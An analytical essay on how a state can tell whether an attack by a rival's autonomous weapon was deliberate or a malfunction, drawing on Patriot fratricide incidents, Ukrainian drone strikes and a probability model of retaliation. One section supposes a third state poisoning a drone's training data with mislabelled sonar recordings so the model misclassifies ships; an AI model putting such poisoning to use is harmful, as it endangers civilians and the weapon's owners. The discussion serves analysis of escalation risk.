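# When a Rival's AI Weapon Malfunctions and the Attack Looks Deliberate

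## Background: autonomous weapons and unintended escalation

An autonomous weapon can attack another state's forces without anyone ordering it to, and that state may believe the attack was deliberate policy. Suppose a country stations a fleet of armed undersea drones off its coast indefinitely, to launch missiles at the source of any attack on the country. Two warships from a neighbouring state cross the country's territorial sea in innocent passage, the right under international law for foreign ships to travel through coastal waters as long as they do nothing hostile there. The drones' software classifies the crossing as the start of an attack, and the drones fire on both ships and sink them.

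The neighbour's government has a few hours to decide whether the sinking was deliberate. It knows where its ships were and what they were doing, and it may soon know whose missiles hit them, but it does not know whether anybody in the other capital wanted them sunk. If somebody did, more attacks may be coming, and the neighbour could lose the rest of its fleet by waiting. But retaliating could start a war over a software fault. The government that owns the drones may know little more at this point, since its engineers may need weeks to find the fault and may never find it.

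A state that has been attacked needs to find out which state's weapon carried out the attack (attribution of origin) and whether that state's leaders or commanders intended it (attribution of intent). Missile fragments can point to a manufacturer, but they can't show what the leaders or commanders intended.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. The definition includes weapons with a human supervisor who can call off an attack, as long as the weapon can begin one without the supervisor's consent. It excludes semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only targets an operator has chosen, such as one particular flight of enemy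 aircraft rather than enemy aircraft in general.

That last definition depends on the owner's intention. A drone that can choose its own targets can still count as semi-autonomous if its owner means to use it only against targets that a person has chosen. A foreign navy that recovered the drone could learn what it can do, but not which rules its owner had adopted for using it.

The directive's wording is also in dispute. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023, and according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Donald Trump ordered another revision by early September 2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. The 2023 definition is good enough for the problem of the sunken warships because it identifies the feature that causes the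 trouble, that once someone switches the weapon on, no person has to choose the target before it fires.

An unintended engagement is an attack by a weapon on something its commanders did not mean it to attack. The Department of Defense also counts excessive harm to bystanders as an unintended engagement. A malfunction is a failure of hardware, software or a trained model that makes the weapon act outside its design, and an unintended engagement can happen without one. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre stress this in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They write that an autonomous weapon may follow its programming exactly and still do what no commander would have wanted a person to do in the same situation. Their example is the instruction "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which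 a ship's captain can interpret but the machines of 2021 could not. AI models have since become far better at following loosely worded instructions, but that helps only if the weapon carries such a model and somebody has given it the instruction.

The US military's stated aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapons still accomplish their missions. The Department of Defense points out that the lowest possible risk would come from never attacking anything. A state that fields autonomous weapons has therefore knowingly accepted some chance of hitting the wrong target. Even a victim convinced that nobody ordered the attack may well hold that against the state.

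Some autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. Warships and military bases carry guns and missiles that can, under human supervision, shoot down incoming missiles that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The US directive exempts such defensive systems from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons must pass.

Weapons that search for targets are newer, and the examples come from the war in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two. In 2024, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones descended on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous attack. The drones' maker said that AI had identified the targets within an area that people had selected. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to any operator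 killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near where people were sheltering.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who is campaigning for a treaty, uses these cases to ask who is legally responsible for the deaths, but they also bear on escalation. If the Russian operators meant to hit only the tanks, the three deaths resulted from an unintended engagement, regardless of why the drone failed to clear the building. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so Ukrainian officials did not have to judge from this one explosion whether Russia was hostile. The undersea case is harder because the two states are at peace when the missiles leave the water.

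### Four explanations of an attack

A government whose ships have just gone down may be facing any of four things.

The rival's leaders, or commanders acting within their authority, may have ordered the attack. With most weapons, a victim will think of this explanation first. It is also the one that calls for a military response, because people who chose to attack once can choose to do it again, and may stop if the consequences are severe enough.

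The attack may also have been the work of a disobedient subordinate. National leaders have imperfect control over their own forces, according to the CNAS paper, and an officer may attack without permission or against orders. An undersea drone has no captain on board, so the disobedience has to come from whoever activates it, sets its patrol area or loads its list of targets. A government might even choose automation to exclude people who could disobey. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control of them. A victim that knew its rival had automated for this reason would find it harder to believe that a rogue officer was responsible.

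The weapon may have malfunctioned, as in the undersea case. If so, no one on the other side wanted the attack. Threatening punishment will not change how faulty software behaves, though it may persuade the owner to switch it off. The victim may also still be in danger, because if the other drones in the fleet run the same program, they may attack the next warship that passes, even as the owner's government prepares an apology.

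Lastly, a third party may have interfered, for example by corrupting the data used to train the drones' software to recognise threats, or by hacking the drones after their owner had finished testing them. The third party may have wanted an attack even though the state that owned the drones did not. Retaliating against that state would then punish another victim of the interference, and might be what the third party wanted.

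Under the Department of Defense's definition, a "failure" can result from human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, enemy cyberattacks, jamming, decoys or situations that nobody anticipated. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), repeats the 2012 version of this definition and adds that a weapon that has failed may continue to function, but "in a very altered way". The broad category suits designers, who have to guard against all of these causes. Victims need to distinguish between them, because a coding mistake and a cyberattack may produce identical wreckage but point to different culprits.

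One kind of case fits the four explanations poorly. Suppose the drones worked as intended, but their designers had never considered warships in innocent passage. Nobody ordered the sinking, disobeyed orders or interfered with the drones, and an inspector would find nothing broken. As with a malfunction, the leaders didn't want the sinking to happen. But the evidence would look much more like evidence of an order, because the drones did what they were built to do, and a suspicious neighbour could say so with some justification.

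### Two kinds of escalation, and false alarms

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a conflict can worsen without anyone planning it. One is accidental escalation, in which a state commits an act it did not intend. They mention technical malfunction, human error and incomplete control over military forces as causes. The sinking of the warships is accidental in this sense, and it would also be accidental if a disobedient officer had launched the missiles. They do not list sabotage by a third party, but it fits the definition because the drones' owner intended no attack.

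In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not know that its act crosses a line that matters to its adversary. For example, Horowitz and colleagues expect that autonomy could make it possible to shadow submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A government might order undersea drones to do this and think of it as ordinary surveillance. Its rival relies on those submarines staying hidden so that it can strike back after a nuclear attack, and it may see the shadowing as preparation for a first strike. If the rival then sinks the drones, the conflict has escalated even though every weapon worked and every order was obeyed, because the first government misjudged what its rival would tolerate.

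A single crisis can involve both accidental and inadvertent escalation. Suppose one state's drones sink two of a neighbour's ships by accident, and the neighbour responds by bombing the drones' base. The neighbour intends a limited and proportionate response, but doesn't know that the base also houses part of its rival's nuclear command system. The bombing is inadvertent escalation because the neighbour chose to attack but escalated the crisis further than it intended.

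Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no accidental war, although accidents had raised tension between countries many times. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from armed forces in which people made nearly all the decisions to fire, and both attackers and victims could reason about what a person in the other's position probably meant.

False alarms differ from misread attacks, although discussions of AI and war often conflate the two. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not taking place, as when a radar operator sees missiles on the screen when none have been launched. If the government can wait, it will learn that the alarm was false when nothing arrives. After a real strike, the government knows it has been hit but is uncertain why, and waiting will answer that only if somebody investigates or the rival explains itself.

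False alarms and misread strikes also differ in who owns the faulty machine. In a false alarm, it belongs to the state that believes it is under attack, which can inspect the machine, check it against other sensors and ask its operators how often it goes wrong. In a misread strike, it belongs to the rival, which may have every reason to refuse an inspection. The undersea case involves both problems, because the drones' software raised a false alarm about two harmless ships and the drones then carried out a real strike on the other side of the border.

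### The claim about predictable rivals

Some analysts conclude from this danger that a state is safer when its rival's autonomous weapons are predictable. If the neighbour had known how the drones normally behave when warships pass, it might have recognised that the sinking was abnormal and held its fire. A state would therefore have an interest in the quality of its enemy's weapons.

Calling a weapon "predictable" can mean that it is reliable, so it seldom does something its owner did not want, or that other states can tell in advance what it will do and so recognise when it does something else. A reliable drone might malfunction only once in fifty years, yet foreign navies might still have no idea what it will do. An unreliable one might malfunction every few months, but always in the same way and under the same conditions, so that neighbouring states learn to expect it.

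The broader idea that a rival's accidents can endanger one's own country owes much to Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. His *Technology Roulette* (2018) argues that technological superiority is not the same as security, because complex military technologies bring accidents and unforeseen effects, and those of other countries can do a state as much harm as its own. A state should therefore care how safely its opponents handle these technologies and be willing to work with them on safety.

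Horowitz and Scharre applied the idea to a single shot. States in a dispute use limited force to send messages, and a warning shot from a crewed ship sends one because a person decided to fire it. When an autonomous system fires, the other side may not know whether the shot was a signal or an accident. In the CNAS paper, they also raise a broader concern that policymakers judge adversaries by their capabilities and intentions, and the spread of AI through armed forces could leave them knowing less about both. They propose confidence-building measures, meaning exchanges of information, notifications and rules of conduct that help prevent a conflict nobody intended. Their precedents include the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded in 1972 to avoid miscalculation between their forces. In 2022, according to NOTUS, Horowitz was the Pentagon official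 tasked with updating Directive 3000.09.

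## How an autonomous weapon comes to attack without an order

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) says that to keep control of an autonomous weapon, operators need to predict what it will do where they use it and correct it if it does something else. Most unordered attacks begin when operators predict the weapon's behavior wrongly, and they cannot correct it if they lose the radio link.

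### Conditions the training did not cover

Engineers teach a modern target-recognition system to tell a warship from a freighter by giving a learning program thousands of labelled examples. The program works out a rule from the patterns in them, so nobody writes the rule out. This lets the system cope with some situations that no one described in advance. For the same reason, as Kramer notes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), a report for the New York Times, no one can fully predict what the system might do.

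Suppose the engineers trained the drones on simulated raids, in which warships approached the coast in pairs, and on recordings of harmless traffic, nearly all of it fishing boats and freighters. Two warships in innocent passage resemble the raids far more than the harmless traffic. Unless the designers added a category for things unlike anything in the training data, the software has to put the ships into one of its existing categories. It classifies them as attackers, perhaps with a high confidence score, because that score often reflects only how much better the ships fit that category than the others.

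The navy may have tested the drones properly by its own standards, first during development and then in realistic conditions at sea. The flaw could still have come from poor data, from testers who misread their results, or from commanders who sent the drones into waters that didn't suit them. Or the designers may have deliberately let the drones fire on weaker evidence, because a drone that holds fire until the evidence is overwhelming will miss some real attacks. Each reduction in the evidence required puts more harmless ships at risk.

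Nothing looks faulty to the neighbour, because the missiles flew straight and hit military targets. Since every drone in the fleet runs the same model, the drones might sink a second pair of warships a week later, and the neighbour would probably conclude that it is facing a campaign. After several sinkings, an analyst might notice that the drones attack only ships travelling in pairs and begin to suspect the software, but a single sinking would not reveal that pattern.

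### Weapons that follow their programming

The Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its radar tracks objects in the air and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the jet met the computer's criteria, which were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought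 the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

The battery also sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. If they had waited, the jet's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Several safeguards had failed separately. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers knew little about what else was in the sky. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but their training had not focused on spotting false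 alarms.

The British summary mentions no bug in the classification software. The computer applied its criteria and the crew followed their rules of engagement. A person launched the missile, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. But in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

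US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, most of which concerned the Patriot and its crew. The two countries were close allies and had shared their evidence openly, but their public accounts still stressed different causes.

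Between rivals, an attack of this kind would look much like an ordered one, and just like an attack by a badly trained model. Written criteria could help afterwards, because the weapon's owner can show them to other people, who can check that a descending jet or a warship in innocent passage meets them, whereas a trained model contains no such list.

### Faults in software and controls

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot units fired again. They left the units in automatic mode but ordered the launchers kept on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. Hawley describes how this arrangement led to the death of a US Navy pilot in early April.

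The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher fires if it is ready and has a target, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker switched on near where the ballistic missile should have been. An F/A-18 was there, and the interceptor destroyed it.

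Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that Patriot radars could generate such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. A sensor fault therefore produced the false target, and because a control was badly designed, the system fired when it had only been ordered to prepare.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that they knew they had fired on an aircraft. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the shootdown, according to a December 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. The weapon, the victim and the investigators all belonged to the same country's armed forces,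 so a foreign government could hardly count on getting an explanation sooner.

Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that the software misclassified objects in the air. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crews did not hear about it in training. Ding blames the way armed forces buy software, because contractors work through a fixed sequence of stages and soldiers try the product only near the end, when it is too late to redesign it. He also cites a Patriot failure in 1991, when a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran kept a battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists already had a fix but had not treated it as urgent, because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting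 it.

Sometimes the victim of such a fault can see that the target makes no sense, or that the attack came at a moment no planner would have picked, and a government that wants an innocent explanation can point to that. But the wreckage won't show that a confusing control caused the attack. In the F/A-18 case an officer had even given an order, and a foreign intelligence service that intercepted it could easily have taken it for an order to attack.

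The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot. Ding doubts that this would have prevented much, because operators had little time and poor information for deciding whether to overrule the computer. During the war, after the second shootdown, the Air Force had already gone further and withdrawn the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. That stopped the accidents. By Hawley's account it also put the Patriot out of action, because units would often have had too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile landed, but luckily no more missiles came.

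### Interference by another state

Suppose that a hostile third state corrupts the undersea drones' training data to make them misjudge threats. It might add a few thousand sonar recordings of passenger ships labeled "warship". The model learns this false association along with the true ones, and otherwise behaves normally. The saboteurs know that the drones may now fire on something harmless, though they may not particularly want that to happen.

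A cruise ship from the neighbouring country then sails past with 1,000 passengers. The drones' software classifies it as a naval vessel about to attack, and the drones launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on the neighbour's territory.

It matters a good deal when the saboteurs did their work. If they corrupted the data before the owner's final tests, thorough tests might have exposed the problem. If they broke into the drones afterwards, worked out how the model functioned and altered it, then the owner tested one weapon and sent a different one to sea. (The timing also affects whether the owner is responsible under international law.)

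The neighbour sees a simultaneous strike on a naval headquarters and a crowded cruise ship. A competent enemy would hit the headquarters first. The ship has no military value, so the strike on it could suggest either a mistake or an enemy willing to kill civilians. Nothing at either site reveals the third state's involvement. From outside, a poisoned model also looks the same as one that careless engineers trained on bad data, because both have learned a wrong rule. The evidence that would distinguish them is in the history of the training data, on the owner's computers. An owner that says it was hacked may be telling the truth, but it would have a strong reason to say so even if it were not.

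### A chain reaction between two fleets

The causes so far all involve misidentifying the target, but two fleets of drones can also fight without that mistake. Suppose State A and State B each build undersea drones, train them separately and test them in conditions that seem reasonable. Neither navy has planned for its drones to meet another country's. Then A's drones detect B's just outside A's territorial sea.

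1. A's drones move slowly closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and records the echoes, to find out what B's drones are and what weapons they carry.
2. B's drones, which have been trained to jam an adversary's active sonar, drown out the pulses with noise.
3. A's drones are set to treat jamming as hostile, and fire warning shots near the source.
4. B's drones are built to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction. They fire missiles at each of A's drones and sink them all.

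None of these rules is outlandish on its own. Navies inspect unknown vessels near their coasts, jamming hurts nobody, and under the US Navy's own legal handbook a warning shot is not a use of force. The weakest rule is probably A's response to jamming, since jamming is not very threatening and A could have given a milder warning first. But neither fleet had a rule to sink a vessel for using sonar, and neither government decided to do so. Each navy wrote two of the four rules, and the sinking happens only when all four operate in sequence.

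Warning shots rely on the recipient understanding them as a demand to stop or leave. B's software had a rule for responding to shots but no separate rule for warning shots, so it would have launched the same missiles at a crewed ship that fired the same warning.

A's government learns that B has destroyed its drones in international waters, while B's government learns that A fired first. Both reports are accurate. When each side's engineers check their own software, they will find that it worked as designed, which may make each government more suspicious of the other. To an outsider, the exchange looks like an ordinary skirmish that two commanders allowed to escalate. Only its speed might seem unusual, if the whole sequence took less time than a commander would need to consult anyone.

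A person in the chain might not have stopped it. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, as Ding recounts. Nobody died. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. The pilot also had to judge from a radar signal what the battery was about to do, and got that wrong too.

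### A weapon that nobody can call back

A broken radio link lets a weapon repeat a mistake, though it seldom causes the first mistaken shot. Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by the damage it can do before a person can correct it. A weapon that needs a person's approval for each shot can make one error before it has to wait, but one that nobody can reach may keep hitting the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

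A lost link can also turn an intended attack into an unintended one. A government might send drones against a rival's port during a crisis, then reach a ceasefire and order them back, but the order might not get through. The rival is then attacked an hour after being promised a ceasefire, which looks like treachery. It cannot tell from the explosion whether the drones missed the recall signal, had a fault that made them ignore it, or were never sent one because the promise was a lie.

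Jamming in Ukraine is a reason to build drones that need no link to an operator. Ukrainian analysts found that Russia's V2U drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The drones carried computers able to run AI software, and on the battlefield they appeared to select targets independently and to coordinate using visual markings.

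The drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was a different type, the Molniya, which resembles a model aeroplane. Kramer reports that people had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it got close, its onboard AI was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. On the way in, it crashed into a wall and exploded. The dead were a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48.

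People made most of the decisions. They chose the city and the petrol station, trained the software to look for certain objects, and launched the drone. The software made the final selection, but as far as anyone knows it did not select the wall or the three people near it. The case is therefore a poor example of a machine starting an attack on its own. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. That is true of the tanks, but the operators also selected the place.

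Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators argue that the drone was autonomous. According to the summary of their findings in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), it was one of a group of about six drones that had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so the experts could read its stored terrain images and the code that they said showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

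Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. However, the journalists took those photographs inside two other drones, and Meduza points out that their report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The modules prove that the Russians put capable computers on board. The claim that the computers picked targets rests mainly on the word of Ukrainian experts, whose country is at war with Russia. Still, the missing antennas make it hard to see who else could have picked the targets at the end of the flight.

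Those missing antennas are also a clue victims usually won't have, because a drone that has lost its link by accident still carries a radio and looks like one under somebody's control.

### How much testing can rule out

Testing can find many of these faults, and it did find the one that mattered in the Patriot's case. But no test before deployment can detect tampering that happens afterwards. A navy can test its drones against other machines, but unless it has stolen a copy of its rival's software, it has to guess how the rival's drones will respond. Scharre adds that as a system grows more complex, its parts can interact with each other and with their surroundings in too many ways to check. He wrote that in 2016, before trained models had made the problem worse by removing the written rules that an inspector could read.

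Militaries are testing the newest weapons partly in combat. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, Meduza reports, and Ukraine has been running its own tests in Crimea. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone in the July strike had been trained in virtual reality. Combat shows how a weapon performs outside a simulation, but it can be a poor way to learn why the weapon went wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when a drone flies without a link, no one can verify what it detected or targeted, even after the strike. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode, so the Ukrainians who recovered them may know more about certain failures than the drones' builders do.

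Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. If a weapon errs with probability *p* in each encounter, its chance of completing *n* independent encounters without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need about 3/*p* encounters with no errors. Showing with that confidence that undersea drones attack fewer than one in a million harmless ships would therefore take about three million error-free encounters with such ships. A simulator can generate that many, but only with the kinds of ships its designers thought to include.

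Even a very low error rate can lead to disaster, as the Patriot's record shows. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. At that rate, testers watching 5,000 sorties in peacetime trials would have had a 78 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

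But the Patriot seldom had a real target. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units in the war, of which two hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. Ding counts 12, includes the clash with the F-16, and gets 25 per cent. The owner of such a weapon can truthfully say that it almost never attacks a friendly aircraft, even though roughly one in five of its attacks is a mistake. A fleet of undersea drones may go years in peacetime without meeting a real attacker, so the share of its attacks that are mistakes could be far higher.

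## Inferring intent from a single attack

A victim may know whose weapon fired and still not know why. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border that shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkey's own airspace, with several prominent Turkish politicians on board. Nobody disputes that the battery was Russian, but Russia says it does not know why the system fired. It suspects a fault in the autonomous targeting, and Turkey has no way to check.

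Cyberattack researchers encountered this problem earlier. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, point out that investigators may trace an attack to a military building and still not know whether the government sanctioned it or someone inside went rogue. The problem also arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which is about tracing such agents to their owners, counts harm as intentional only if the owner deployed the agent to cause it, so identifying the owner is not enough to establish intent.

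Suppose the neighbour in the undersea case is sure where the attack came from. It still has to estimate the probability that the attack was deliberate. With only one attack as evidence, it has to start from how often such attacks are deliberate and how often they are accidental.

### The probability that an attack was deliberate

Let *d* be the number of deliberate attacks of a given kind that the victim would expect from its rival in an average year, and *m* the number of malfunctions that would look the same from outside. Before any further evidence comes in, the probability that the rival intended the attack is the deliberate share of the total:

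*q* = *d* / (*d* + *m*)

Only malfunctions that look like attacks count towards *m*. A drone that blows up in its own harbour doesn't count, because no neighbour would mistake that for an attack.

A disobedient officer or a saboteur could also have caused the sinking. If retaliating against the rival's government would be a mistake in those cases too, the victim should add the yearly rates of both to *m*.

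The result depends on the owner's politics as much as on its engineering. When a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, Britain had no reason to think that the United States wanted to kill British airmen, so *d* was practically zero. *q* was therefore practically zero too, however good or bad the Patriot's software was. If a hostile state had owned the same battery with the same faults, *m* would have been the same, but *q* might have been close to 1.

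### When retaliation is worth the risk

Let *B* be what the victim gains by punishing a real attack, for instance because the rival is less likely to try again. Let *C* be what it loses by punishing an accident, which could be a war with a state that did not want one. On average, retaliation is worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*, compared with zero for holding fire. The victim should therefore retaliate when

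*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the retaliation threshold. It excludes the loss of the sunken ships, because that loss is the same whatever the victim does next.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the rule to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer and describes the threshold as a trade-off between failing to treat a sick patient and treating a healthy one.

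If punishing an accident would hurt the victim as much as punishing a real attack would help it, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm would be twenty times the benefit, as it might be between nuclear powers, the threshold is about 0.95. For a weak victim, *B* may be zero or negative, and then the victim should not retaliate even if it is certain of intent. Edwards and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Syria did not blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility Syria was building. Syria probably knew who had done it, but it had no good way to respond, and accusing Israel and then doing nothing would have hurt Syria's reputation.

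### How better weapons can lead to more wrongful retaliation

In this invented example, the rival deliberately attacks twice a century (*d* = 0.02), the victim's threshold is 0.5, and only the malfunction rate changes.

| Malfunctions a year (*m*) | Probability of intent (*q*) | Victim's response | Accidents punished per century | Real attacks unpunished per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.20 | Holds fire | 0 | 2 |
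| 0.008 | 0.71 | Retaliates | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.0008 | 0.96 | Retaliates | 0.08 | 0 |

With the least reliable drones, the victim assumes that any attack is probably an accident, so it punishes neither accidents nor real attacks. When the owner eliminates nine-tenths of the malfunctions, an attack is more likely to be deliberate than accidental, so the victim punishes every accident that still happens. After another tenfold improvement, the victim still punishes every accident, but there is only one every 1,250 years.

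A partial gain in reliability can therefore raise the number of wrongful retaliations. The victim starts to retaliate once *m* falls below *dB*/*C*, which is 0.02 in this example. Wrongful retaliations peak just below that point, at nearly two a century.

By its own accounting, the victim is still better off with the improved drones. It suffers fewer than three attacks a century instead of ten, and it retaliates because it expects to gain from doing so. But *C* covers only the harm the victim itself suffers from making a wrongful strike. It leaves out the people the strike kills in the other country and any third country the war draws in.

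For a partial improvement to backfire, the chance of retaliation must also rise steeply as *q* rises. Governments differ in how much risk they will accept, and outsiders can only guess their thresholds for retaliating. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the victim would retaliate with probability *q*, and wrongful retaliations would fall with every improvement, from 1.6 a century to 0.57 and then to 0.08.

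The victim also has to act on its own estimate of the malfunction rate, which may be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.08 but the owner's boasts have convinced the victim that it is 0.008. The victim will punish all eight accidents a century, unless the accidents lead it to revise its estimate. A victim may also fail to consider malfunctions at all, which amounts to setting *m* at zero. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a language model playing a national leader in a simulated nuclear crisis blamed its rival's accident on the rival's character.

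### Reliability and predictability to outsiders

Further evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. At *m* = 0.008, the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the attack was deliberate. Evidence that is five times more likely after a malfunction than after an order cuts those odds to 0.5 to 1. The probability that the attack was deliberate, *q*, then falls from 0.71 to 0.33, and the victim holds fire.

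Such evidence could come from knowing how the weapon malfunctions. Suppose a neighbouring navy has learned that the undersea drones tend to mistake pairs of warships for raiders. Pairs are involved in 90 per cent of malfunctions but would be involved in only 18 per cent of deliberate attacks. The neighbour therefore does not retaliate when the drones sink a pair, but does when they sink a lone ship, which raises *q* to 0.95. Wrongful retaliations fall from 0.8 a century to 0.08, the same reduction as if the owner had made the drones ten times more reliable.

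But the drones are no more reliable than before, since they sink just as many ships by accident. Reliability determines *m*, while predictability to outsiders affects how strongly the evidence can point to a malfunction. An owner could improve only reliability by fixing most of the faults without telling anyone what the remaining ones look like, or only predictability by publishing a list of faults it can't fix.

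The drawback of this predictability is that the neighbour leaves unpunished the 18 per cent of real attacks that happen to hit pairs. A rival that knew this could target pairs on purpose.

A more reliable weapon can also make an accident harder to recognise. At *m* = 0.0008, the odds of intent start at 25 to 1, and the sinking of a pair lowers *q* only to 0.83, so the victim retaliates. The victim would hold fire only if the evidence were more than 25 times as likely after a malfunction as after a deliberate attack.

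Unusual behaviour alone does not show that a weapon malfunctioned. The CNAS paper suggests that states agree on rules for how autonomous weapons behave, because foreigners can watch what a weapon does but cannot see its code. A country might declare, for example, that its drones fire only when fired upon. If a drone then fires first, the country's neighbours know that it broke the rule, but not whether it malfunctioned or the government ordered a surprise attack. Captains can still use the declaration to avoid provoking the drones, but to infer a malfunction, the neighbours also need to know how the drones fail.

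Armed forces have a reason to limit what other states learn about their autonomous weapons. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon. If an owner discloses that its drones tend to fire on pairs of ships, its enemies also learn how to make the drones fire by mistake.

A victim with allies can ask them to judge the evidence too. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition whose members vote on retaliation and may mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose each of four members would vote to retaliate after 80 per cent of real attacks and 20 per cent of accidents. If retaliation requires three votes, the coalition retaliates after 82 per cent of real attacks but fewer than 3 per cent of accidents. In Aambø's own simulations of four-member coalitions, a majority rule usually struck the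 best balance, and leaving the decision to one member did worst.

These figures assume that the members judge independently, which Aambø calls highly unlikely. After a sinking, allies would probably study the same wreckage and read the same intelligence reports, so they would often be wrong at the same time.

### When the rival reacts

The calculation assumes that deliberate attacks, like bad weather, arrive at the same rate whatever the victim does. Tsebelis (1989) calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by considering the chance of rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed has to consider that the police are making decisions too.

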